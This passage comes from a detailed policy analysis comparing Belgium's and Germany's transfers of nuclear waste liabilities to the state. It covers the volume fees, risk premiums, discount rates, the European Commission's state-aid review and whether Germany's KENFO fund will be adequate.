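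That exception ends five years after the transfer, when Electrabel is freed from the guarantee whatever caused the defect, including a failure to meet the criteria. A special fund within the waste agency then covers the risk, up to €50 million in total. A levy on conditioning services pays for the fund, and Electrabel's share of the levy is at most €25 million over ten years.

These terms favour Engie. Concrete made with the wrong ingredients can take longer than five years to crack, and many packages will be stored for decades before disposal. The state can protect itself by inspecting packages carefully before it accepts them, but inspection cannot reveal undetectable defects. Fifty million euros is also only about 1.4% of the payment for category A. Germany's law is stricter on this point and makes the operator liable for every expense that its non-compliant waste causes.

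### The price of extra waste

Once Electrabel has used all the credit in a category, it has to pay a volume adjustment fee before the state will take anything more. The fee is halfway between two figures. One is the average price that Engie paid for each unit of credit, and the other is the marginal cost, which is what it would cost the state to deal with one more unit:

Fee = (capped amount / number of volume credits + marginal cost) / 2

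Suppose, using hypothetical figures chosen for easy arithmetic, that Engie had paid €1 billion for 10,000 credits, an average of €100,000 each, and that one more credit's worth of waste would cost the state €40,000. The fee would be €70,000.

The marginal cost is usually lower than the average because many costs do not rise with each package. The state has to choose a site, obtain permits and dig the shafts whether the repository holds 10,000 units or 10,001. Engie has already paid its share of these fixed costs through the lump sum. Charging the average of €100,000 would make Engie pay for part of them again, which is the Belgian government's argument for a lower fee. Charging only €40,000 would leave the state with no margin if the extra waste cost more than expected. The midpoint is a compromise with no specific basis in the economics of waste disposal.

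In the example, if Electrabel exceeds its limit by 500 credits, it pays €35 million for waste that costs the state €20 million. If it stays 500 credits below the limit, the state avoids €20 million of costs and refunds nothing. The state gains in both cases as long as its estimate of the marginal cost is roughly right. But if the extra waste fills the planned tunnels and each additional unit costs €120,000, the state loses €50,000 per unit.

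The July 2023 terms, by contrast, ruled out a fee based on marginal cost and capped the fee at the average price per credit. The final formula is better for the state if extra waste is unusually expensive, because the fee can then rise above the average. That helps only if the state identified the high cost before the fees were written into law.

For spent fuel, dividing €10.5 billion by the 15,575 metres of tunnel in the July 2023 terms gives a rough average cost of €674,000 per metre. If the marginal cost is between zero and that average, the fee must be between about €337,000 and €674,000 per metre in 2022 money. The fee rises by 3% a year, so it doubles in about 24 years.

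#### How much the fee discourages waste

The Belgian government argues that the volume credits encourage Electrabel to produce as little waste as possible. This is true once Electrabel expects to use up its credit. In the example, avoiding one more unit would then save it €70,000, so it would be willing to spend up to that amount on better sorting or cleaning.

Below the limit, the operator has much less incentive to reduce waste. If it is certain to have credit left over, producing less saves it nothing on disposal, because the state gives no refunds, even though each extra unit costs the state €40,000. The operator does still save the cost of conditioning and packing the waste, which may be considerable.

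Electrabel will not know until late in dismantling whether it will exceed its credit. If it thinks the chance is 50%, avoiding a unit of waste saves it €35,000 on average, slightly less than the state's cost of €40,000. The two are equal when the chance is about 57% (40,000 divided by 70,000). A credit close to the expected volume therefore gives Electrabel roughly the right incentive to reduce waste, while a generous one removes much of that incentive. A partial refund for unused credits would have preserved the incentive at every level of waste, but the state would have had to return money it might need for overruns.

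The credits do not cover waste produced because of the ten-year extension, so the owners of Doel 4 and Tihange 3 pay the fee on every package of it. This should give them a stronger incentive than they have for the older waste. The contract for running the reactors, the Belgian State's *Phoenix Operation and Maintenance Agreement*, includes these fees in the annual budget.

But the state also owns half of BE-NUC, the joint company that holds about 90% of the two reactors, so it bears about 45% of every fee it receives. The electricity terms are also meant to cover the owners' costs and earn them a return, so the state may bear some of the remaining cost too. Electrabel runs the reactors and makes most of the decisions that affect the waste. How much of the incentive it keeps depends on how strictly the state controls Electrabel's budget.

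### What stays with Electrabel

Under the deal, Electrabel still pays for conditioning, for waste above the credit and for packages that fail the criteria. Engie's description of the deal as a transfer of "all nuclear waste liabilities" is therefore too broad. So is the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's statement, in *The Belgian State and Engie Reach an Agreement* (2023), that the payment would definitively settle Engie's waste obligations.

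Electrabel also has to dismantle all seven reactors. The final contracts include the Belgian State's *Common Terms Agreement* (2023), which defines decommissioning as everything needed to take an installation off the list of sites regulated for radiation protection. That duty therefore ends with a regulator's decision, which is harder to dispute than whether a general promise to clean up has been kept.

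Electrabel's €8.41 billion provision for dismantling and for preparing the waste is an estimate, unlike the payment for the transferred waste. If the work costs more, or if the investments behind the provision do badly, Electrabel and the two EDF subsidiaries that own or owned shares in some of the reactors must cover the shortfall. Engie, the parent company, guarantees the dismantling and the volume adjustment fees. The Belgian state negotiated this guarantee, whereas a German statute makes parent companies liable.

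Some risks moved back to Electrabel during the negotiations. It must transfer all spent fuel in dry storage casks, build a new store for them and take down the existing underwater fuel storage building. It must also pay for a new storage building for certain category B containers if one is needed. These duties made the transferred liabilities easier to price, because the state will receive fuel in a known form instead of unpacked fuel in a pool.

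Belgium will take over its spent fuel stores much later than Germany did. Under the July 2023 terms, the plant sites pass to the state when dismantling is finished or on 1 January 2050, whichever comes first, provided that the sites and the fuel meet the criteria. If dismantling is still under way in 2050, the state takes at least the fuel storage area, and Electrabel keeps the areas where it is still working. Until the transfer, the state has the money for disposal but relies on Electrabel to look after the fuel and prepare it.

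There is one important exception to Electrabel's liability for dismantling. If the life extension itself makes dismantling more expensive, the state pays the difference in a single sum. Electrabel has to prove the increase and cannot ask for more later if the estimate was too low. The two sides failed to agree on the amount, so it went to the commission that reviews nuclear provisions. This shows how difficult it can be to separate the cost of one decision from the rest of a project that will last for decades. (Engie has also announced exclusive talks on selling its nuclear activities to the Belgian state, which could change who holds the remaining duties.)

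### Carbon storage: proof before transfer

Directive 2009/31/EC, the EU's law on storing carbon dioxide underground, sets a stricter test. Operators inject the gas into deep rock, where it has to stay permanently. After injection stops, someone must monitor the site, repair leaks and surrender emission allowances for any gas that escapes. Under Article 18, these duties can pass to the state only after the operator has closed the site and met several conditions.

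All the available evidence must indicate that the gas will remain completely and permanently contained. The operator must show at least that the gas has behaved as modelled, that no leak is detectable and that the site is moving towards long-term stability. It must also seal the site and remove the injection equipment. At least 20 years must normally pass after closure, though the authorities can shorten this period if they are convinced sooner that the gas is contained.

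Before the transfer, the operator must also pay a contribution that covers at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring (Article 20). In case the company fails before then, Article 19 requires financial security from before injection begins until the state takes over.

A waiting period suits carbon storage because engineers can use the early years to compare the movement of the gas with their predictions while the operator is still responsible for mistakes. A similar test for nuclear waste would take far too long. Belgium's reference plan has the deep repository receiving waste from 2070 to 2135, so if Engie had to remain liable until the repository was shown to work, the state would be relying on the company to survive into the next century. Belgium therefore took the money first and accepts the waste package by package. The state still has some control after payment, because Electrabel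 keeps any package that fails the acceptance criteria.

The carbon directive is more useful as a model for handling fault. After a transfer, the state must recover its costs from the former operator if the operator was at fault, for instance because it supplied deficient data, concealed information, was negligent or failed to exercise due diligence. Article 18 sets no deadline for recovering these costs. In Belgium, the conditioning guarantee ends after five years even for packages that never met the criteria, although the July 2023 terms preserve some of the operator's liability under general contract and tort law. Belgium could have kept a longer right to recover costs from an operator that hid a defect, without reopening the price for honest mistakes. Engie would still have had a fixed bill for everything it had disclosed.

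## Setting the price: cost estimate, discount rate and risk premium

Germany and Belgium priced their transfers in the same way. Each started from the sum that the operators' accounts already showed for the transferred duties and added a percentage for the risk that the work would cost more. As a formula:

Price = (1 + p) × Σ [C_t × (1 + g)^t / (1 + r)^t]

C_t is what the work planned for year t would cost at today's prices. Multiplying it by (1 + g)^t adjusts it for t years of cost inflation at rate g. Dividing by (1 + r)^t discounts it to today at r, the return that the invested payment is supposed to earn. Σ adds up the results for every year until the repository closes. That sum is the base amount, and the risk premium, p, goes on top.

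When g and r are close together, cost growth offsets most of the effect of discounting. Belgium assumed cost inflation of 2% and a discount rate of 3%. At those rates, work that would cost €1 billion at 2022 prices adds €626 million to the base amount if it takes place in 2070, when the deep repository is due to start receiving waste. If it takes place in 2135, when the last waste is due to arrive, it adds €332 million, so more than a century of interest removes only about two thirds of the cost.

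### Who chooses the numbers

The cost estimates come mostly from the organisations that do the work. In Germany the utilities made them, and the auditors Warth & Klein Grant Thornton reviewed them in 2015. In Belgium the waste agency NIRAS/ONDRAF estimates the cost of disposal, Electrabel estimates the cost of dismantling, and Synatom, the company that manages the nuclear provisions, estimates the cost of handling spent fuel. A public body, the Commission for Nuclear Provisions (the "provisions commission" below), checks the methods every three years.

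Engineers cannot supply g or r, because both are guesses about the economy over a century. An operator wants a high discount rate and low cost inflation, because both make the transfer cheaper. A government should want the opposite, but it may also want the deal to go through, as Belgium's did in 2023.

While the operator keeps the liability, later reviews can correct a bad estimate. According to the European Commission, the discount rate for Belgium's nuclear provisions fell from 5% in 2005 to 3.5% at the end of 2018, and the rate for spent fuel fell to 3.25% by the end of 2021. For a bill due in 30 years, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 3% raises the present value by 78%. Belgium's operators had to cover such shortfalls. After a transfer the state has to cover them, so the rate used on the day of the deal matters far more than any rate used in earlier accounts.

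### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose a repository would cost €10 billion at today's prices, the bill is due in 50 years, and costs rise by 3.5% a year. The bill will then be €55.8 billion. The price today depends on the discount rate:

| Discount rate | Base amount | With Germany's 35.47% premium | With Belgium's 52.83% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | €6.2 billion | €8.4 billion | €9.4 billion |
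| 3.5% | €10.0 billion | €13.5 billion | €15.3 billion |
| 2.5% | €16.2 billion | €22.0 billion | €24.8 billion |

Lowering the discount rate from 4.5% to 3.5% adds 62% to the base amount, which is more than either country's risk premium. If the state discounts at 4.5% but earns only 3.5%, it will have too little money even with the Belgian premium, and even if the repository costs exactly what the engineers predicted.

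The effect is smaller for earlier bills, and over 20 years the same percentage point adds only 21%. It exceeds the German premium for bills due after about 32 years and the Belgian one for bills due after about 44. The premium is therefore the better protection for the cost of running the interim stores over the next two decades, while the discount rate matters more for a repository that opens in 2070.

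Raising cost inflation (g) by one percentage point raises the price almost exactly as much as lowering the discount rate (r) by one point, so a discount rate that looks cautious on its own may not be. A 3% discount rate with 2% cost inflation gives nearly the same price as a 4.5% discount rate with 3.5% cost inflation.

### Germany: €17.9 billion plus €6.2 billion

The German auditors estimated that the whole job, from dismantling the plants to closing the repository, would cost €47.5 billion in 2014 prices. They assumed general inflation of 1.6% a year and nuclear costs rising 1.97 percentage points faster than that, or about 3.6% a year. At that rate, the bills add up to roughly €170 billion by 2099.

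The German transfer used a discount rate of 4.58%, according to the European Commission's *Decyzja Komisji (UE) 2025/2370* (2025), its final decision on the Belgian deal. This is only about one point above the assumed cost inflation, so discounting reduces the total fairly little. A single bill of €47.5 billion at 2014 prices, due about 23 years later, would have a present value of €38.3 billion, the amount the utilities had in their provisions at the end of 2014. (The real bills are spread over most of a century, so the 23 years are only a kind of average.)

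The KFK started from the €17.2 billion of these provisions that covered storage and disposal, and proposed a payment of €23.3 billion. By the time the operators paid in July 2017, the total had grown to €24.1 billion, made up of a base amount of €17.9 billion and a premium of €6.2 billion.

These last two figures do not quite fit the 35.47% in the law. That percentage of €17.9 billion is €6.35 billion, about €150 million more than the premium. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because at 35.47%, a premium that rounds to €6.2 billion implies a base of between €17.3 billion and €17.6 billion. The most likely explanation is that the law applied the percentage to the base amount at an earlier date. If the base was about €17.5 billion at the start of 2017, six months of interest at 4.58% would have raised it to €17.9 billion by the payment date, while the premium stayed the same. The premium was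 34.6% of the later base.

Germany had told the European Commission that any premium between 34% and 43% was plausible, so the one parliament chose was near the bottom of the range. At 43%, the operators would have paid about €1.3 billion more.

#### What the premium bought

In Germany the premium was optional, and paying it ended an operator's duty to top up the fund. The premium's meaning is clearer than that of most risk margins because operators could compare it with the top-ups they would otherwise have to pay.

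A hypothetical operator with a base amount of €1 billion would pay a premium of about €355 million. If it declines, it pays only the base amount up front, but it has to pay its share of any shortfall whenever the fund looks likely to run short within ten years. If storage and disposal cost 10% more than the base amount in present value, that share is €100 million, and the operator has saved money by declining. If they cost 50% more, the share is €500 million. The two choices cost the same at an overrun of 35.47%.

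Top-ups would also have come late. Invested at 4.58% from 2017, the €355 million would have grown almost sevenfold by 2060, to about €2.4 billion. An operator that declined the premium would therefore have gained unless its top-ups were worth more than that in 2060.

Every operator paid the premium anyway. They may all have expected overruns above 35%, but getting rid of an open-ended bill was worth something to them even if they thought the official estimate was about right. Their decision to pay is therefore weak evidence about whether the premium covers the likely cost.

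### Belgium: how the €15 billion breaks down

The Belgian calculation started from total nuclear provisions of €18.2 billion. The two sides assigned €8.4 billion to the duties that Electrabel keeps and €9.8 billion to those that move to the state. Three quarters of the second amount is for spent fuel. (In April 2026, Brussels Signal's *Belgium takes over entire nuclear fleet from Engie in surprise move* (2026) reported a proposed deal that would pass the dismantling duties to the state as well.)

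In its final decision, the European Commission divides the €15 billion by waste category. Category A waste goes to the surface facility, and category B and C waste goes to the deep repository.

| € million, end of 2022 | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost estimate without contingencies | 1,465 | 496 | 4,797 | 6,758 |
| Contingencies | 145 | 179 | 2,732 | 3,056 |
| Base amount | 1,611 | 675 | 7,528 | 9,815 |
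| Risk premium | 1,889 | 325 | 2,972 | 5,185 |
| Payment | 3,500 | 1,000 | 10,500 | 15,000 |
| Premium as a share of the base amount | 117% | 48% | 39% | 53% |

Contingencies are allowances inside an estimate for costs that usually arise but nobody can list in advance. Here they add 45% to the bare estimate before the premium is added. With the premium, Engie's side pays about 2.2 times the bare estimate.

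The largest item is the deep repository. NIRAS/ONDRAF put its cost at €12 billion for all of Belgium's waste producers. The nuclear plants' waste accounts for about 55% of that, or €6.6 billion. The estimate is an "overnight" cost, meaning what the repository would cost if it could be built at once, with no inflation or interest. It assumes a depth of 400 metres in clay, though Belgium has not chosen a site.

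The €12 billion estimate is also a median, meaning that in the agency's probabilistic model the repository is as likely to cost more as less. A median works for a company's accounts, because accounting rules require provisions only for costs that are more likely than not, but it is unsuitable for a final settlement, since a state that charged it would have about an even chance of losing money on the repository.

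#### What the Belgian premium covers

In March 2023, NIRAS/ONDRAF wrote a confidential technical note on the risks the state would take over. The premium prices the outcomes that the accounts leave out because they are less likely than not. Its main parts, as the European Commission lists them, are:

| Reason | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| The repository costs more than the median estimate, or has to be 600 metres deep | +€4.0 billion |
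| Waste stays in storage longer, or storage costs more | +€0.5 billion |
| Category A packages need more work to meet later disposal rules | +€0.9 billion |
| Electrabel takes on the new fuel store and the dry casks itself | −€0.5 billion |

The repository margin raises the estimate from the model's 50th percentile to its 70th, then adds money for greater depth. If the model is right, there is still a 30% chance that the repository will cost more than the 70th-percentile estimate. The depth margin lowers that chance, but it is still far from certain that the money Belgium has charged will cover the cost.

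These four amounts come to about €4.9 billion. The provisions commission's 2022 review had also cut the dismantling provisions by €642 million, and the government added the part of that cut relating to category A waste to the premium. The detailed calculation gave a range of €5.033 billion to €5.133 billion. The negotiators settled on €5.185 billion because it brought the payment to exactly €15 billion.

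The 52.83% is therefore a result of the calculation rather than a rate chosen in advance, and the last €52 million to €152 million came from rounding up.

The split between the categories is harder to follow. Category A has by far the highest percentage premium, although its disposal facility has a site and a much firmer estimate of €2.6 billion. Its premium of €1.9 billion is about twice the €0.9 billion for category A risks in the list above. Categories B and C together have a premium of €3.3 billion, less than the €4 billion repository margin alone. The category A payment therefore seems to include some of the money for the deep repository's risks.

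This makes no difference to the total if the state receives all three payments, but it did affect when payment was due. The category A instalment was not due until Doel 4 returned on 8 October, according to The Brussels Times' *Doel 4 nuclear reactor officially reconnected to Belgium's electricity grid*. The split also affects the fee for waste above the agreed volume, because half of that fee depends on the average price in each category. Extra category A waste therefore costs more, and extra spent fuel costs less, than if each category's premium matched that category's risks.

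### The argument over 3%

The Belgian government asked the provisions commission which discount rate to use for the transfer. In March 2023 the commission proposed two rates instead of one: 3.17% for the first 30 years, based on the yield of 30-year Belgian government bonds, and 2.17% for the 30 years after that. It set the second rate lower because the state would have no later reviews in which to correct the figure, and because a Bank of England study had found that very long-term interest rates had been falling since the 14th century.

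The government used 3% throughout. It said that the negotiations lasted a year and a half and that the two sides needed a fixed rate to bargain over the payment. This is understandable, but using 3% favours the operator on distant bills. A bill of €1 billion due in 60 years adds €170 million to the price at 3%, and €206 million under the commission's proposal.

Most of the spending comes sooner than that, so the overall difference is smaller. The consultancy Compass Lexecon later worked out which single rate would have given the same result as the two-step proposal:

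| Date | Equivalent single rate | EU insurance benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions commission's advice, March 2023 | 2.82% | 3.45% |
| Signing of the contracts, December 2023 | 3.23% | 3.45% |
| Notification to the European Commission, June 2024 | 3.04% | 3.30% |
| Opening of the EU investigation, July 2024 | 3.08% | 3.30% |

On this evidence, 3% was slightly too high when the provisions commission gave its advice and slightly too low when the parties signed. The gap at the time of the advice is worth a little under €0.5 billion on the base amount, less than a tenth of the premium, assuming that spent fuel costs fall due in 30 years on average and the other waste costs in about 11. These are the averages Belgium gave for its spent fuel and dismantling provisions as a whole.

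The table also shows how much the price depends on the date. Changes in bond yields moved the equivalent rate by 0.4 points in nine months. That would change the base amount by about €1 billion, even if the waste and the plans for it stayed the same.

The insurance benchmark is the ultimate forward rate, a very long-term interest rate that the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, publishes for valuing distant obligations. Belgium used it as an upper limit. But the final decision includes a caution that the rate may not suit this case, because pension funds can expect further contributions and the Belgian fund receives only one.

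Belgium also pointed to the French utility EDF, which discounts its nuclear liabilities at 4.5% and expects its dedicated investments to earn more than that over the next 20 years. This comparison is less convincing because EDF's figure is an expected return on a mixed portfolio, and the actual return may be lower. If a state discounts at the return it hopes for, the operator benefits immediately through a lower price, while the state bears the risk that the return falls short. With a rate close to government bond yields, the benefit of any higher return goes to whoever bears the investment risk.

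### Why the two premiums cannot be compared directly

| | Germany | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Base amount | €17.9 billion | €9.8 billion |
| Risk premium | €6.2 billion | €5.2 billion |
| Premium in percent | 35.47% | 52.83% |
| Total | €24.1 billion | €15.0 billion |
| Value at | July 2017 | End of 2022 |
| Discount rate | 4.58% | 3% |
| Assumed cost inflation | About 3.6% | 2% |
| Discount rate after cost inflation | About 0.9% | About 1.0% |
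| Quantity of waste covered | All of it | A fixed volume, with a fee for more |

Belgium told the European Commission that its premium was higher than Germany's and even above Germany's plausible range of 34% to 43%. That is true in percentage terms, but the percentage depends on what the base includes. If Belgium had moved its €3.1 billion of contingencies from the base to the premium, the premium would have been 122% and Engie would still have paid €15 billion.

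The two premiums also cover different risks. Germany took all the waste for one payment, so its premium has to cover the risk of more waste than expected. In Belgium, Electrabel pays for waste above its volume credits. The Belgian premium therefore has to cover fewer risks, which is a better argument for the Belgian deal than comparing the percentages.

Belgium's case for its discount rate has a similar problem. After cost inflation, its rate is nearly the same as Germany's, although Belgium described it, at 1% after inflation, as more conservative than the rates in earlier transfers. Before inflation is subtracted, Belgium's 3% looks much stricter than Germany's 4.58% because the German auditors assumed that nuclear costs would rise almost two points faster than other prices, while Belgium assumed that they would rise at the European Central Bank's 2% inflation target.

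This makes cost inflation the weakest part of the Belgian price. The provisions commission had warned that Belgian construction costs, as measured by the ABEX index, rise faster than 2%. Belgium replied that ABEX covers houses and residential buildings, that its differences from consumer prices come from temporary conditions, and that the contingencies already allow for the higher cost of nuclear facilities. The first point is fair, but it doesn't follow that nuclear construction is cheaper than the index implies, and the German auditors' figure suggests the opposite.

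If Belgian waste costs rise 1.97 points a year faster than general inflation, as the German auditors assumed, the base amount should have been about €16.3 billion instead of €9.8 billion. The higher figure exceeds the whole payment, including the premium. Cost growth of about 1.7 points a year above inflation would be enough to use up the premium. This rough calculation uses the same average delays as before, 30 years for spent fuel and 11 for the rest. The true figures are probably worse for the state, because the repository costs it took over come later than the on-site storage costs that Electrabel kept.

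The contingencies would absorb some of this, as Belgium argued, but they were also meant to cover ordinary surprises in the work. Any part of the premium spent on inflation cannot also pay for a deeper repository.

### How the European Commission judged the two prices

The European Commission had to check both prices because an underpriced transfer subsidizes the operator. When it approved the German transfer in 2017, it accepted the 4.58% discount rate as proportionate, partly by comparison with EIOPA's rates. Belgium later relied on this decision as a precedent for both its method and the size of its premium.

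In July 2024 the European Commission agreed that Belgium had used the right method. The base amount rested on the best available numbers, and auditors had certified the provisions. The Commission also saw advantages for the state, which would have the money even if Electrabel failed and would keep any surplus. But it had doubts about the discount rate, which had come down only slightly although nobody could revise it after the transfer. The government had also not followed the advice to use a much lower rate after 30 years. Too high a rate would also make the fee for extra waste too low, since the fee is based on the same provisions.

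It was also unclear whether the premium covered construction inflation, underestimated building costs and poor investment returns, the other risks the provisions commission had warned about. The European Commission therefore could not yet conclude that the €15 billion kept the aid and the risk of overruns to a minimum.

The state's payment for extra dismantling costs caused by the life extension was also still undecided. The provisions commission set the amount in October 2024, but the published version of the final decision gives only a range of €100 million to €500 million.

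On the main question, Belgium defended its figures and did not change them. It supplied the table of equivalent discount rates, the detailed calculation of the premium and its reasons for assuming 2% inflation. The European Commission approved the deal on 21 February 2025, leaving the €15 billion and the rules of the cap unchanged. The approval appeared in the Official Journal on 16 December 2025, when MLex's *Belgian nuclear reactor state aid approval published by EU* (2025) summarised the Commission's conclusion that the support was limited to the minimum necessary.

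EU Reporter's *Nuclear energy* lists three safeguards among the grounds for finding the aid for the waste transfer proportionate: a limited volume with an adjustment fee, conditioning requirements, and cost control by Hedera, the public institution that holds Engie's payment. These safeguards limit how much waste the state has to take, what condition it arrives in and what the waste agency can charge for handling it. They have little effect on how fast prices rise between now and 2135 or on what the money earns in the meantime.

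## Keeping the money until it is needed

The price of a liability transfer is based on the assumption that the money will earn 4.58% a year in Germany and 3% in Belgium for decades. If it earns less, the risk premium covers the shortfall first, and taxes cover the rest. KENFO, which invests the money in Germany, has nine years of results, while its Belgian counterpart, Hedera, has little more than one.

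### How KENFO works

KENFO is a foundation under public law that reimburses the environment ministry each year for storage, the site search and the repositories. DAS INVESTMENT's *Anja Mikus geht in den Ruhestand* describes the foundation's money as capital to be used up, because it earns returns but receives no new capital. The operators owe nothing more, and the law bars the federal government from adding any.

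A pension fund can raise contributions after a decade of poor returns, and it normally has new members paying in. KENFO has neither source of money. If its investments do badly or the waste costs more than expected, it can only try to earn more from what is left, or its money will run out sooner.

KENFO gives its investment horizon as 80 years and allocates 30% of its investments to private equity, private debt, infrastructure and real estate, which are hard to sell quickly. That is reasonable for a fund that pays out only about 3% of its assets a year, because the other 70% more than covers the next few reimbursements and the state won't need most of the money for decades. Geschwill (2026) reports in *Kenfo fährt Rekordergebnis ein* that the portfolio's equity share is now well above its target and that KENFO wants to double the infrastructure share.

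### What the fund has earned so far

KENFO returned 6.2% in 2025 and paid the federal government €823 million (Hansen, 2026, *Atomfonds Kenfo mit Rendite von 6,2 Prozent*). Its payments since 2017 total about €5.3 billion. After gaining another 7.9% in the first half of 2026, it still held about €28 billion in July, more than the €24.1 billion it started with.

(Earlier in 2026, DAS INVESTMENT put the assets at €25.6 billion. A gain of 7.9% on that sum gives €27.6 billion, so the two figures fit together.)

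The fund's worst year was 2022, when it lost 12.2%, according to Awawda and Wimmers. It made gains in 2023 and 2024. Because KENFO has to make payments, recovering from a loss of that size is harder for it than for a fund that makes none. A fund that falls from 100 to 87.8 needs a gain of 13.9% to return to 100. If it also pays out 3 in the same year, it needs 17.9%, because the money it paid out no longer earns returns.

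KENFO's money has to last most of a century, so its average return is more useful than its return in any one year. If it made its €5.3 billion of payments evenly over the period, it must have earned a little over 3% a year to have €25.6 billion at the start of 2026, and about 4% a year to have €27.6 billion six months later. Six months of rising markets therefore added most of a percentage point to the average annual return of the previous eight and a half years, and a fall in markets could remove it just as quickly.

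An average of 4% is above KENFO's own target of 3.7% but below the 4.58% built into the price. A euro that the operators paid in 2017 for work in 2080 would grow to €16.80 at 4.58% but only to €9.86 at 3.7%, which is 59% as much. The 35.47% risk premium covers this difference for bills due before about 2053. For later bills, returns of 3.7% would use up the whole premium and leave nothing for cost overruns.

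The payments are also large compared with the target. The €823 million paid out in 2025 was about 3.2% of the fund. If KENFO earned 3.7% and kept paying out at that rate, its assets would grow by about 0.5% a year. The German auditors expected nuclear costs to rise by about 3.6% a year. The most expensive part of the work, building the deep repository, has not begun.

Anja Mikus, who has run KENFO since 2017, told reporters in July 2026 that she was cautiously confident about the future. She named the Iran war and the high prices of technology companies as risks that could cause a marked setback. She was talking about the markets, and her view does not settle whether the fund is large enough. *KENFO findet Mikus-Nachfolger* (Daum, 2026) reports that Daniel von Borries will take over when she leaves at the end of 2026. Mikus also wants KENFO to manage money for a planned state pension scheme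 from 2028, but this would not add to the money for waste.

### A repository decades late

In 2022 the federal repository company BGE announced that choosing a site for the deep repository would take much longer than planned. The target had been 2031, and the official range is now 2046 to 2068. *Assessing the Long-Term Funding Adequacy and Generational Equity of State Funds* (Wimmers, Awawda and von Hirschhausen, 2025) cites estimates as late as 2074. Even if the site were chosen in 2046, Germany would finish the work well into the 22nd century, after KENFO's 80-year horizon ends in 2097.

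If the repository is delayed, the money for it stays invested for longer, which helps the fund as long as the money grows faster than construction costs. But the waste also has to stay in storage for longer, and the 2017 price did not include the extra years of guards, maintenance and licences.

Which effect is larger depends on the return. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a repository costs €10 billion at today's prices and is due in 25 years, that storage costs €300 million a year, and that both costs rise by 3.6% a year. Choosing the site in 2068 instead of 2031 would postpone everything by 37 years:

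| Present value | At the 4.58% in the price | At KENFO's 3.7% target |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by building the repository later | €2.3 billion | €0.3 billion |
| Spent on 37 more years of storage | €7.4 billion | €10.6 billion |
| Net cost of the delay | About €5 billion | About €10 billion |

The delay costs twice as much at the lower return. At 3.7% the fund grows barely faster than the bills, so waiting makes the repository only slightly cheaper, and the state pays almost the full cost of the extra storage. The example leaves out the cost of replacing casks and buildings that may not last long enough.

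### Whether KENFO's money will last

The most thorough independent test of the fund is a study that has appeared in several versions, with different titles and methods. The latest version is *The Financial Risks of Delays in Nuclear Waste Disposal* (Awawda and Wimmers, 2026), published in *Energy Policy*.

The study uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The main random input is the date when Germany chooses a site. A later date delays the work that follows and changes its cost. The model then calculates the return KENFO would have to earn to cover all the costs. The revised preprint of December 2025 used 300,000 simulations across three scenarios and reached the same main results.

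KENFO would need to earn 5.91% a year even under optimistic assumptions, and 6.63% in the worst scenario. Otherwise it would need a one-time payment of up to €31.07 billion in 2024, which is more than the operators paid in 2017 and more than the fund holds now.

Over 50 years, money grows about sixfold at 3.7% a year and almost eighteenfold at 5.91%. KENFO's 6.2% return in 2025 falls inside the required range, but the fund would have to average about that for several generations, and its average so far is about 4%.

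The delay explains only part of the gap. The best and worst scenarios are 0.7 percentage points apart, while the best scenario is already 2.2 points above KENFO's target. A quick decision on the site would therefore help, but the fund would still be short. Wimmers and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the money was unlikely to suffice even if the site search had gone to plan. (Their conference abstract gives the injection needed in that case as "at least" €31.07 billion. The published study gives the same figure as a maximum, which is the safer reading.)

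These results depend heavily on the auditors' 2015 review of the utilities' cost estimates, because nobody has made an independent estimate since. The true cost could be lower or higher.

Cost inflation matters just as much. If nuclear costs rose one percentage point a year more slowly than the model assumes, the necessary return would fall by roughly one point. Cost growth would have to be about 2.2 points lower to bring the necessary return down from 5.91% to KENFO's target. The size of the shortfall is therefore very uncertain, but KENFO would have enough only if the model had a large error or several smaller ones in the same direction.

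Awawda and Wimmers suggest reducing delays or putting in more money. In their conference abstract, they also mention seeking higher returns from potentially riskier investments. Riskier investment is a doubtful remedy for a fund that cannot collect new contributions. A portfolio that might earn 6% would probably hold more shares, and a loss like that of 2022 would hurt it more. Putting in more money is safer, but parliament would first have to lift the ban on federal contributions.

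An injection also might not save taxpayers money. If the government borrowed €31 billion at 3% and KENFO earned 3.7%, the state would gain 0.7% a year for taking investment risk, and it would lose money in a decade of poor returns. Fairness is the better argument for paying early, because the people who used the electricity would bear more of the cost. An injection would also force the government to publish and defend an estimate of the shortfall, which the current arrangement doesn't require until the fund is nearly empty.

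### Funds that can ask for more money

Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund pays for decommissioning nuclear power stations that now belong to EDF, and the government covers any shortfall. In 2020–21, the fund needed about £10 billion of public money.

British taxpayers therefore paid for a gap similar to the one German taxpayers may face, but they paid while the fund still had decades to invest the money. Germany's ban on federal contributions protects the current budget but leaves later budgets exposed to a shortfall.

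Swiss operators pay into two funds, one for decommissioning and one for waste disposal, and their contributions change with each five-yearly cost study. The OECD NEA (2021) describes this kind of arrangement as adapting continuously to new information on costs, policy, plant lifetimes and returns.

The Swiss operators' costs also rise when the funds' investments do badly. KKG (2026), the company behind the Gösgen reactor, publishes its yearly costs in a normalised form, calculated as if both funds had earned a long-term target return of 2.75%. Without that adjustment, the cost of its electricity would vary with the financial markets. The Swiss target is almost a percentage point below KENFO's, although part of the difference probably reflects Switzerland's lower interest rates and inflation. It is still odd that Switzerland assumes the lower return, since it can correct a wrong assumption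 later and Germany cannot.

KKG's report also shows the weakness of relying on operators. In 2025 the Gösgen reactor ran for 3,436 hours, compared with 8,007 the year before. The company's normalised costs hardly changed, at 346 million francs, but it produced less than half as much electricity, so the cost per kilowatt-hour rose from 4.44 to 10.10 centimes. An operator can probably get through one such year, but if several came just after a new study had raised the contributions, the right to charge more might be worth much less than it appears.

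### What finality costs the state

The adequacy study allows a rough estimate of what Germany's right to charge its operators more might have been worth. The operators' €6.2 billion risk premium would have grown to about €8 billion by the end of 2024 at the fund's average return. In the worst scenario, the fund would fall €31 billion short even with that money. If the operators had kept the duty to top up the fund and paid no premium, the shortfall would have been about €39 billion, and the state could have tried to collect it from them.

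| Extra money KENFO needs, as of 2024 | Gap without the premium | State's loss from finality if operators could pay everything | If they could pay half | Share the state would have to collect to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €8 billion | None | Gain of €4 billion | 100% |
| €10 billion | €18 billion | €10 billion | €1 billion | 44% |
| €31 billion | €39 billion | €31 billion | €11.5 billion | About 20% |

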